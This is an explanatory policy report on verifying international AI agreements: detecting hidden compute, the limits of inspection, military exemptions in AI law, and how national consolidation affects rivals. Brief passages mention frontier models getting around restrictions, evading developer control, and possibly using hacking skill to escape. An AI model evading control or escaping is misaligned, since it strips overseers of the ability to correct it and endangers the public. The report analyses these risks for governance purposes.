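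Progress in distributed training has also weakened one of the signals, the volume of data exchanged between sites. Seferis and Fist considered experiments with models of up to a billion weights and argued that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a large, regular exchange of data to detect. The sites training Covenant-72B communicated every 30 steps and compressed their updates 146-fold, cutting traffic more than 4,000-fold in total. Each site uploaded an average of roughly 12 megabits per second, about as much as a couple of high-definition video streams. That amount would hardly stand out in a busy data center, so providers would have to look for heavy computation combined with regular exchanges rather than volume alone.

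Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently. One way to do this might be to train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them only at the end. Researchers have tried this on small models, but it wasn't known to work at frontier scale. If it did, Seferis and Fist think governments might need chips that can securely report what work they have done. They say this technology would take two to four years to build into new hardware. Cloud monitoring also doesn't cover chips that an evader owns, so a regime would still need to register those.

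## How large an AI program could a state hide?

Unlike private evaders, a government can keep spending out of public accounts, put chips on military bases, alter electricity records and jail people who talk. Estimates of how much hardware could escape an agreement run from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than a million. Even the middle of that range would be enough for a frontier-sized training run. The danger therefore depends mostly on how quickly a program of that size could advance and whether anyone would find it in time.

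### What a covert program has to conceal

A covert program needs chips above all. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as violations come to need less hardware. New chips are easier to control because few factories make them, nobody can yet build a frontier chip factory in secret, and governments could halt production if all else failed.

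A consolidation regime would start with poor information about who owns the world's frontier AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. It has traced only 15 percent of the total to specific data centers. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with customs records and spies should do better. But at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

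A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may miss smaller ones. A state could also build underground or generate its own power. The nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a military could perhaps run a large cluster without using the public grid.

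In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers a single hidden site that performs 10^27 FLOP in two years. A longer run would make little sense, because a project that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. The site would need about 20,000 H100s, 32 megawatts and at least 5,000 square meters for the chips and their cooling. It could draw its power through a bigger user's electricity meter, but Parshall assumes this would go unnoticed only if the host used at least five times as much power as the chips. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, use that much power, and inspectors could visit them all.

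Smaller sites would take more visits. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number is similar to the 30,000 or so inspections that American workplace safety officials carry out each year.

Utilities have already solved a version of this problem. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Each site drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to decide where to look. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

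But that utility wanted to find the growers. If the state is hiding the chips, the utility may answer to the people responsible, and foreign inspectors would need meters or records that the state couldn't falsify. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. Grid monitoring is therefore much better suited to a government policing its own territory than to one checking on a rival.

A program also needs people, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors whom developers credited by name on well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A program will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

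Recent American efforts to track chips in China suggest that intelligence agencies would find some sites and miss others. Fortune (2026) describes a report, citing a US official, that DeepSeek had filled a data center in Inner Mongolia with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The US government apparently knew about the data center but wasn't sure how the chips had got there.

Bloomberg reported Chinese plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware. People familiar with US investigations said they hadn't known about the projects in Xinjiang and doubted any smuggling network could bring more than 100,000 such chips into China. Even the low end of Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate is nearly three times that number.

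### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying by national agencies. Governments could start using these three with little preparation.

The other three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. All three need more research, and engineers would have to make and install a lot of equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and financial audits as supplements because a determined state could get around them.

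Much of the verification technology is meant to check what declared chips are doing. This matters for covert programs because a state could hide forbidden training inside a declared data center. Inspectors would compare the power a site used with the power its declared work should need. They would also repeat random parts of that work on trusted chips to see whether the results matched.

Such checks have a margin of error, and even a small one could leave many chips unaccounted for. Plan A's scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029. If sensors consistently missed 1 percent of the work, two million H100-equivalents could be doing other work undetected.

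The main technical remedy for undeclared chips is to track every chip from the factory until it is destroyed, or at least to check random samples. A stronger remedy would be to make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission, so that hidden chips would soon become useless. But a state could take its time trying to break this control, and similar security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one that Intel had built to a high security standard. Existing chips may have flaws that nobody can repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

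Whistleblower programs are simpler, but a technician can't report a cluster as undeclared without knowing what the employer has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see the relevant declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. Both measures would need the suspected government's cooperation. A refusal would be informative but wouldn't reveal where the chips were.

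MIRI's draft treaty would also make it harder for a covert program to test new ideas on monitored hardware. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show the code to inspectors, who would check that it used only approved methods. A covert program could therefore safely test a forbidden method at scale only on hidden chips.

The most careful judgment on timing comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It concludes that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It makes several worst-case assumptions, including that distributed training works with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly. The proposed scheme would need special devices in data centers, plus a jointly inspected data center that could analyze the results without exposing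 either side's secrets. If the other side didn't cooperate, satellites and spies would reveal only general information about its activities, such as how much it was investing in chips and power.

An agreement made in the next year or two would therefore have to begin with the weaker methods, just when a state could hide chips most easily. Friedman makes this criticism of Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan calls for declarations and monitoring equipment to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its scenario reaches that coverage in about three years. Yet the plan's own assessment lists much of the essential work as not started or behind schedule.

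Friedman also objects to calling the system "trustless", because each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring equipment and the people who judge the evidence. The initial declaration seems the most serious weakness, since later inspections would not be meant to cover any chips a state had left out of it.

Stronger monitoring also creates privacy risks. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to the unencrypted text of most AI use, at a time when nearly everyone would depend on AI. The designs by Harack and colleagues should limit what inspectors learn about each other's secrets, but they would do less to stop a government from reading its own citizens' data.

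### How many chips might escape

The MIRI researcher's range of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is a personal guess. It includes chips that owners hid before the agreement and gaming chips that were modified and pooled. At the speed Parshall assumes, 500,000 H100s would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

A program at the top of the range, with 500,000 H100s, would be hard to hide in one place. With cooling, the chips would draw about 800 megawatts, nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The most efficient chips Parshall considers would reduce this to about 470 megawatts. Even then, a state would need at least 47 sites to keep each one below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably spot it.

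The AI Futures Project made a more detailed estimate, for Plan A, of how many chips China could get without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. It assumed that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts and that both governments are competent. The estimate is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 percent confidence, and one of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5 percent. The same author thinks an American program could hide a similar share, though the team has studied that less closely.

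Half a percent of 200 million H100-equivalents is one million, but the scenario's covert project has only about 500,000. A reader of the supporting analysis found a median of 1.5 million, which didn't allow for the chance of detection. These differences matter less than they seem to, because the range covers a factor of 14.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is of a similar size and offers a rough check. But most of the buyers could use their chips openly, and inspectors under a treaty would find many of those chips in ordinary data centers. A state could therefore probably hide fewer chips than it could smuggle.

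Plan A also makes the problem harder by letting the world keep building chips. Inspectors would have to account for 97.5 percent of a total stock of 20 million H100-equivalents to rule out a hidden stock of 500,000, but 99.75 percent if the total were 200 million.

A state might not need to avoid suspicion, as long as the evidence stayed ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of Plan A, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can clearly show that the other side has launched missiles. Evidence of a covert AI program would probably come from experts who disagreed about what it meant, and a government might hesitate to act on it.

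### How much a shortage of chips would slow the program

According to a July 2026 model built on the AI Futures Project's forecasting work, if a leading developer lost nine tenths of the computing power it uses for research and training, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to eight times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because developers can partly make up for missing chips with better software. The model treats AI development as one long training run. Each year, capability grows by the FLOP spent on training multiplied by software efficiency, the amount of useful training each FLOP provides. When the chips disappear, progress at first falls to a tenth of its previous rate. It then partly recovers because researchers keep improving the software, though more slowly than before because they can run fewer experiments.

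In the long run, the slowdown N from cutting computing power by a factor of c is

N = c^((a + b) / (1 + b))

where a measures how strongly research depends on computing power and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that a is 0.5, so that a tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of about 3.2, and that b is 1. These values are only for illustration, but they give a slowdown of 10^0.75, or 5.6 times. If improvements never got harder, b would be zero and progress would slow by only the 3.2-fold loss of research effort. If they got harder very quickly, software could hardly compensate and the slowdown would approach the full tenfold.

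The model may overstate what the smaller project could achieve, because it assumes that the developer can always keep improving its existing AI system. Some advances might require training a new one from scratch.

Plan A's covert project faces a much larger shortage. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, 200 times what the covert project has. With the same illustrative values, the formula gives a slowdown of about 53 times. The formula may not hold for a gap this large, since the model's creator was unsure that it held even for a tenfold cut today. But it explains why Plan A predicts that a small covert project would advance slowly.

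How much protection this gives depends on how far the covert program is from a dangerous system. A program running 53 times slower than an unrestricted developer would need more than four years to do what the developer could do in a month, and 53 years to do what the developer could do in a year. One of Plan A's authors therefore says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to greatly speed up AI research.

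The covert program could also use other people's discoveries. Another Plan A author estimated how much of the lawful developers' progress would leak under three policies. "Total research transparency" would publish training code and algorithms but protect model weights. "Filtered transparency" would let selected auditors and researchers see the code in long-term isolation and release agreed safety information. "Algorithmic security" would isolate those auditors and researchers almost completely.

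| Policy | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights kept safe | Total progress that leaks | Safety information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

The author's own table labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent figures as progress "defended", but the totals make sense only if they show what leaks. Half of all progress is supposed to come from algorithms and data, and the other half from training compute, which leaks only through the weights. For total transparency, the leak is therefore

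0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × (100% − 90%) = 38.5%

Plan A recommends openness despite this leak, because outsiders could then check whether developers were being safe. To limit the damage, it would restrict research into better algorithms and let lawful developers advance mainly by adding chips, which a spy can't copy, but this works only if the restrictions hold.

One reader of the plan pointed out that a human brain may perform the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, close to the speed of an H100. If someone found algorithms as efficient as the brain, even the smallest estimated hidden stock of chips could run thousands of human-level minds. Nobody knows how hard such algorithms would be to find.

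One Plan A author puts the overall risk at around 20 percent over ten years that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the lawful developers to respond. This is a personal judgment, and a high figure for a plan whose scenario ends well. Another author expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would leave little doubt that no covert project existed. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

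### How long earlier weapons programs stayed hidden

The Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret weapons programs after joining treaties that prohibited them.

| Program | Approximate time hidden | How others found out | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years from 1975, when the treaty took effect | A senior scientist defected in 1989 | Produced weapons on a large scale |
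| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 10 years from 1981 | Inspections after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War | No bomb |
| Libyan uranium centrifuges | 8 years from 1995 | Western spies penetrated its supplier's network | No working enrichment plant |
| Syrian reactor | 6 years from 2001 | Israel obtained photographs in 2007 | Israel bombed it before it started |

The Soviet biological weapons program is the most troubling case for plans that rely on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale remained secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. There had been a warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

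If each employee had decided independently whether to talk, the secret could hardly have lasted so long. In a police state, fear affects everyone at once, and few people know enough to reveal the whole program. China's government could probably keep AI staff quiet in a similar way, at least if it chose them carefully and didn't let them travel.

Iraq shows how little inspectors can learn if they see only what a state declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq carried out secret work elsewhere on the same site. Some of that work used huge electromagnets to enrich uranium, an old method that Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they looked only for the kind of cluster that leading companies use.

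Satellites had photographed the Syrian reactor too, but an ordinary-looking outer building hid its shape, and pictures from inside confirmed what it was. British and American spies detected Libya's program through its imports because they were watching the network that sold them. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned about violations from national intelligence agencies.

These cases aren't good evidence that an AI program would stay hidden for a decade. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the IAEA gained wider powers after its failure in Iraq. A large AI program also needs a steady supply of electricity and of chips, which very few companies make. But the list can include only programs that were eventually found, and even the one found soonest stayed hidden for six years. AI has changed so much in the past six years that finding a covert program after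 six years might be too late.

Secrecy also slows programs down, and none of the three nuclear efforts produced a weapon. But a covert AI developer could start with open weights or a stolen model, while the nuclear programs had to build or buy nearly everything.

Intelligence agencies can also report a program that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after claiming that Iraq had revived its weapons programs, and searchers then found no active program. MIRI expects frightened governments to demand proof of compliance and, if they don't get it, to destroy the other side's AI infrastructure. A false alarm could then start a war, so a regime would need evidence good enough to clear an innocent state as well as catch a guilty one.

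### Should the regime run a shadow project?

If lawful developers stopped work on frontier AI, nobody outside a covert program would know what such a program could achieve. Some people have therefore suggested a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would give a closely supervised team about as many chips as a covert program might have and see how far it got. The results could help governments decide how urgently to search for covert programs and how many hidden chips they could tolerate.

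The danger is that the team might succeed and make a critical attempt itself. The MIRI researcher, who takes no firm position, says the proposal can look like risking disaster to pursue a threat that may not exist. The researcher argues that if international supervision could make such work safe, there would be no need for a ban. A successful shadow project would also create methods and weights that the covert program could steal.

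A more limited version seems easier to defend. The team could measure how quickly small models were getting cheaper to train and stop well before the dangerous level. The measurements would give some warning of what hidden chips could do, but would be least informative about the final steps, where the danger is greatest.

Plan A has less need for a shadow project because its lawful developers would keep advancing with far more chips than any covert program. One of its authors thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

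## Do AI rules reach military and intelligence programs?

A government may not need to hide its AI program, because most AI rules leave out military and intelligence work. So far these gaps have affected how armed forces use AI more than who trains frontier models. There is no public evidence that any military has trained a frontier model, and the companies that supply the armed forces remain subject to civilian rules. But a government that merged frontier development into its own project could put most of that work outside those rules.

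### What the exemptions cover

Some rules exempt AI used for certain purposes, such as defense. Others apply only to companies, or only to services offered to the public, so they exclude most military work without an explicit exemption.

| Rule | What falls outside it | If one model serves civilian and military users |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A purpose: systems used only for military, defense or national security | The model's developer keeps its duties; a purely military system built on the model is exempt |
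| Council of Europe AI convention | Two purposes: national security, on conditions, and national defense | Civilian activities stay inside |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing in particular, because taking part is voluntary | The developer may offer the model for testing |
| California's SB 53 | A source of risk: lawful federal activity | The developer keeps its duties but can leave out risks from lawful federal use |
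| China's generative AI measures | Anything not offered to the public | The public service is inside and the military version outside |

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers mixed uses. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act. An army's use of a civilian system is exempt, but a military system loses its exemption if the police adopt it.

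The Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and its military exemption mentions only "AI systems". The research exemption elsewhere in Article 2 covers "AI systems or AI models", which suggests the difference is deliberate. A company that offers a frontier model in Europe therefore keeps its duties even if armies are among its customers. But those duties begin when the company puts the model on the market, so an army that trained a model for its own use would probably never trigger them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

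The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in 2024. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. Another clause excludes "matters relating to national defence" without any conditions. The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the organization's founding statute. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption. That slightly overstates it, given the conditions, but a state can exclude the exempt activities from the convention's own oversight.

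American federal rules exempt nobody because they require so little of AI developers. Under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other selected partners get it. The order states that it cannot be used to create a mandatory license. By September, senators were negotiating a stricter bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would apply to companies, so it would not by itself bind a government laboratory.

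The draft could displace the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which makes the largest frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that these include a model evading its developer's control and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators added an exemption during drafting for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". It is unclear whether the exemption would apply if a model escaped control while the Pentagon was using it lawfully, because the company could attribute the harm to the federal activity and the state could attribute it to the model.

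China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover a research institute that develops a model but offers no public service, so the army needs no exemption. Chinese laws that mention the armed forces tend to exempt them as an institution. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

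### Why governments insist on exemptions

The EU's exemption exists partly because its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which leaves the EU little authority to regulate national armies. Recital 24 adds that public international law is a better framework for weapons. Neither point fully explains why the exemption also covers private companies. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that covering them conflicts with earlier rulings by the EU's top court, which applied EU law to companies that governments ordered to handle data for security purposes. A future ruling could narrow the exemption.

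Secrecy is a reason in every country to exempt military programs from AI rules. An enemy could learn from a public risk report what a military model can do and how to defeat it. American officials have shown the same caution about weapons, repeatedly declining to discuss which ones had gone through the Pentagon's review of autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The need for secrecy is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against outside inspection, since inspectors can hold security clearances.

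Fear of rivals is harder to address. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for American military and intelligence AI, accuses competitors of using AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promises "technical overmatch" against them. A government that believes its rivals use AI this way will not accept limits on its own forces unless those rivals accept them too and can prove it, which domestic laws can't ensure.

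### Can the military police itself?

Exempt programs still have rules. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, requires AI in the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct what a system does. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, and the agencies must develop standard testing methods and review their policies every year. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the memorandum and the executive order as a turn toward caution, prompted partly by AI models that had got around restrictions.

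An older rule covers weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review most new weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by early September. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

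A military would probably take AI control seriously, because armed forces depend on a chain of command and a commander has no use for a system that ignores orders. The US Navy, which regulates its own submarine reactors without a civilian license, says it has never had a reactor accident. But the Soviet navy also regulated itself, and a reactor leak aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refueling in 1985 each killed at least eight people. How well self-regulation works evidently depends on the institution. Both navies could also learn from reactor accidents, which might not be possible after a failed critical attempt to control an AI system.

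The American AI rules have more specific weaknesses. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that Directive 3000.09 bans no weapon, never requires a "human in the loop" and exempts cyber weapons. The cyber exemption matters for frontier AI because the best models are good at hacking and might use it to escape. The office that would test autonomous weapons under the Senate bill faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

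NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights. A later president could replace NSPM-11 just as easily, and part of the policy is in a classified annex.

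One provision of NSPM-11 deliberately reduces outside control. Agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or significantly modify an AI system that American forces rely on. This protects the military from a supplier switching off a system in wartime, but a company that discovered a serious fault in its model would also need permission to fix the military's copy.

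The Pentagon has also asked for models that refuse less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, but then withdrew the confirmation.

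These rules mainly cover whether a system works and who is responsible for its use. Neither NSPM-11 nor Directive 3000.09 limits the size of a training run or requires anyone outside the government to approve one, so a military program could follow both and still make a critical attempt.

China's military publishes much less about its internal rules, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. Beijing has endorsed human control of weapons in diplomatic papers since at least 2021, but those papers don't create inspections or penalties.

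### The naval-reactor clause

Arms control has dealt with military exemptions before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but does not forbid nuclear-powered warships. The IAEA wrote its standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s and included a clause, paragraph 14, for states that might want such ships. The clause lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a "non-proscribed military activity", which in practice means fuel for naval reactors.

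Before a state can exempt nuclear material from inspections for a military activity, it has to tell the IAEA and promise that the material won't go into weapons. The two then agree on when inspections will stop and what the state will report. The state also has to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The IAEA can't demand classified details or veto the military activity. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

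No state had completed such an arrangement by the end of 2025. Canada planned a nuclear submarine fleet in 1987 but dropped the idea two years later. Brazil, which is building its own submarine and can enrich its own uranium, has opened talks with the IAEA. Australia, the other test case, agreed with the United States and Britain in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and expects the first from the United States in the early 2030s.

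The fuel for those submarines is weapons-grade uranium. Outside experts estimate that each reactor holds several hundred kilograms, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. To reassure other countries, the three partners promised to deliver the reactors as welded units, which would make the fuel very hard to remove. Australia also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These promises go well beyond anything in paragraph 14.

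China still objects. It argues that the clause was never meant to let nuclear powers hand over weapons-grade material, and that all IAEA members should decide how to apply it. In October 2025 President Trump said that South Korea could also build nuclear-powered submarines. No state used the exemption for half a century, but several have become interested in it within a few years and are only now settling its details.

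A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a state withdraw chips from inspection for military work. Inspectors could count the chips before and after, as they would with uranium, but they would not learn from this how the chips had been used in between. Once a model was trained, its owner could copy the weights and return every chip. A critical attempt could also happen while the exemption was in force, in which case resuming inspections afterwards would be useless.

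Counting the exempt chips would at least limit how much training was possible. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 32 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year. An exemption for only 32 chips would be nearly useless to a state's armed forces, but an exemption for 10,000 would let them perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, some 300 times the ceiling. A workable clause would therefore have to let inspectors confirm that the exempt chips were running existing models and not training new ones. MIRI's lighter inspections of military sites have roughly this purpose.

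### Who trains the military's models?

The US military buys its frontier models from private companies. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes, and OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. That maximum is about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Contracts of this size can pay for adapting a frontier model but not for building a series of them.

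GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, already offered Google's Gemini when it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Classified networks also run commercial models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work done with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

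Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow use for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. The dispute shows that a supplier can try to set limits where the law sets none, but that a government with several suppliers can use another one.

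Nothing public suggests that the armed forces have better models of their own. NSPM-11 orders agencies to speed up purchasing to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. A better classified model is possible, but building it would require the same scarce chips and researchers as any other frontier project.

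Chinese military researchers also appear to start from other people's models. Reuters reported in 2024 that some of them had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. Adapting an open-weight model takes much less work than training a frontier model, and it is nearly impossible to prevent. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the military reuse of commercial models makes controls on AI proliferation unworkable, and suggests that governments may have to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

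In 2026 governments are doing the opposite. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, who calls the line between civilian and military AI "increasingly blurred". For frontier training, though, this blurring has an advantage, because a model that a company sells to both markets comes under the civilian rules on its developer, even if those rules may be weak.

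This could change under NSPM-11. The memorandum states a preference for commercial models but lets agencies develop their own when security or the mission requires it. It also orders a plan for government access to advanced computing, which should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These facilities might only run purchased models, but they would also give the government some of what it needs to train its own.

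### What a government-run project would change

If Washington merged frontier development into one project and ran it as a defense program, existing rules would barely apply. California has little power to regulate a federal agency. The EU could act only if the project offered its models in Europe for civilian use. Under the executive order's voluntary tests, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, would judge a project that the same department might be running. A private contractor could still have some duties under state law, but Congress could remove them.

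The United States has combined these roles before. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, and it later both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics said it could not do both jobs properly, and in 1974 Congress gave the job of regulating civilian plants to a separate agency. The weapons plants continued to regulate themselves, with serious safety and pollution problems, until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board's experts have security clearances and can inspect the plants, but the Energy Department can reject their recommendations.

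An AI project could have a board like this from the start, with the power to stop a training run. Congress would have to write that power into the law creating the project, because no current rule grants it. The board would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which would have to rely on the word of American government inspectors.

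## Does consolidation in one country speed up its rivals?

No government has merged its frontier AI developers yet, so the evidence on how rivals would react is indirect. An American merger would probably push China to try harder, but a chip shortage would limit how much it could speed up. The history of the Soviet atomic bomb suggests that proof of a decisive new weapon alarms a rival more than a project to build one does. A rival that can't keep up may also turn to sabotage.

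### How a merger looks from outside

Consolidation can create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to make itself safer, another can't be sure those steps are defensive, and its response leaves both less safe. A government would gather chips and leading researchers, tighten security and publish less whether it was preparing a careful project or a bid for dominance. Its stated reasons might not reassure other states, and the congressional commission that called for such a project in 2024 wanted to reach AGI first.

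A rival would most fear another state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state, including nuclear-armed ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains two views of what makes that fear dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty, because states are most likely to miscalculate while they can't tell how far their rivals have got. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage is concerned about speed, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. A closed national project could increase both dangers, since it would hide its progress and might also move faster.

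James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let any state escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to disable all of an enemy's weapons at the first attempt, despite decoys and backup systems, and could never rehearse the attack realistically. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, an American merger would give them less reason to panic. But as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter, stability depends on what leaders believe, and a mistaken fear could start a war.

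Reassuring rivals would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often identical, so a state could prove that its project was peaceful only by letting foreigners see its military and economic secrets.

### Forethought's case, step by step

Forethought first considers the size of the American lead. A country far ahead has less need to hurry and can more easily pause when the work becomes dangerous, so speeding up now could reduce racing later. A merger might lengthen the lead by pooling chips that separate companies now use.

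China could cancel that gain with a smaller speedup of its own. Suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous capability and Chinese developers are 31 months from it, a lead of seven months. If a merger made the Americans 25 percent faster, they would get there in about 19 months, and their lead would grow to nearly 12. If China then became 18 percent faster, the lead would return to seven months. If China matched the full 25 percent, the lead would shrink to less than six months, and both countries would reach the capability sooner than they would have without the merger.

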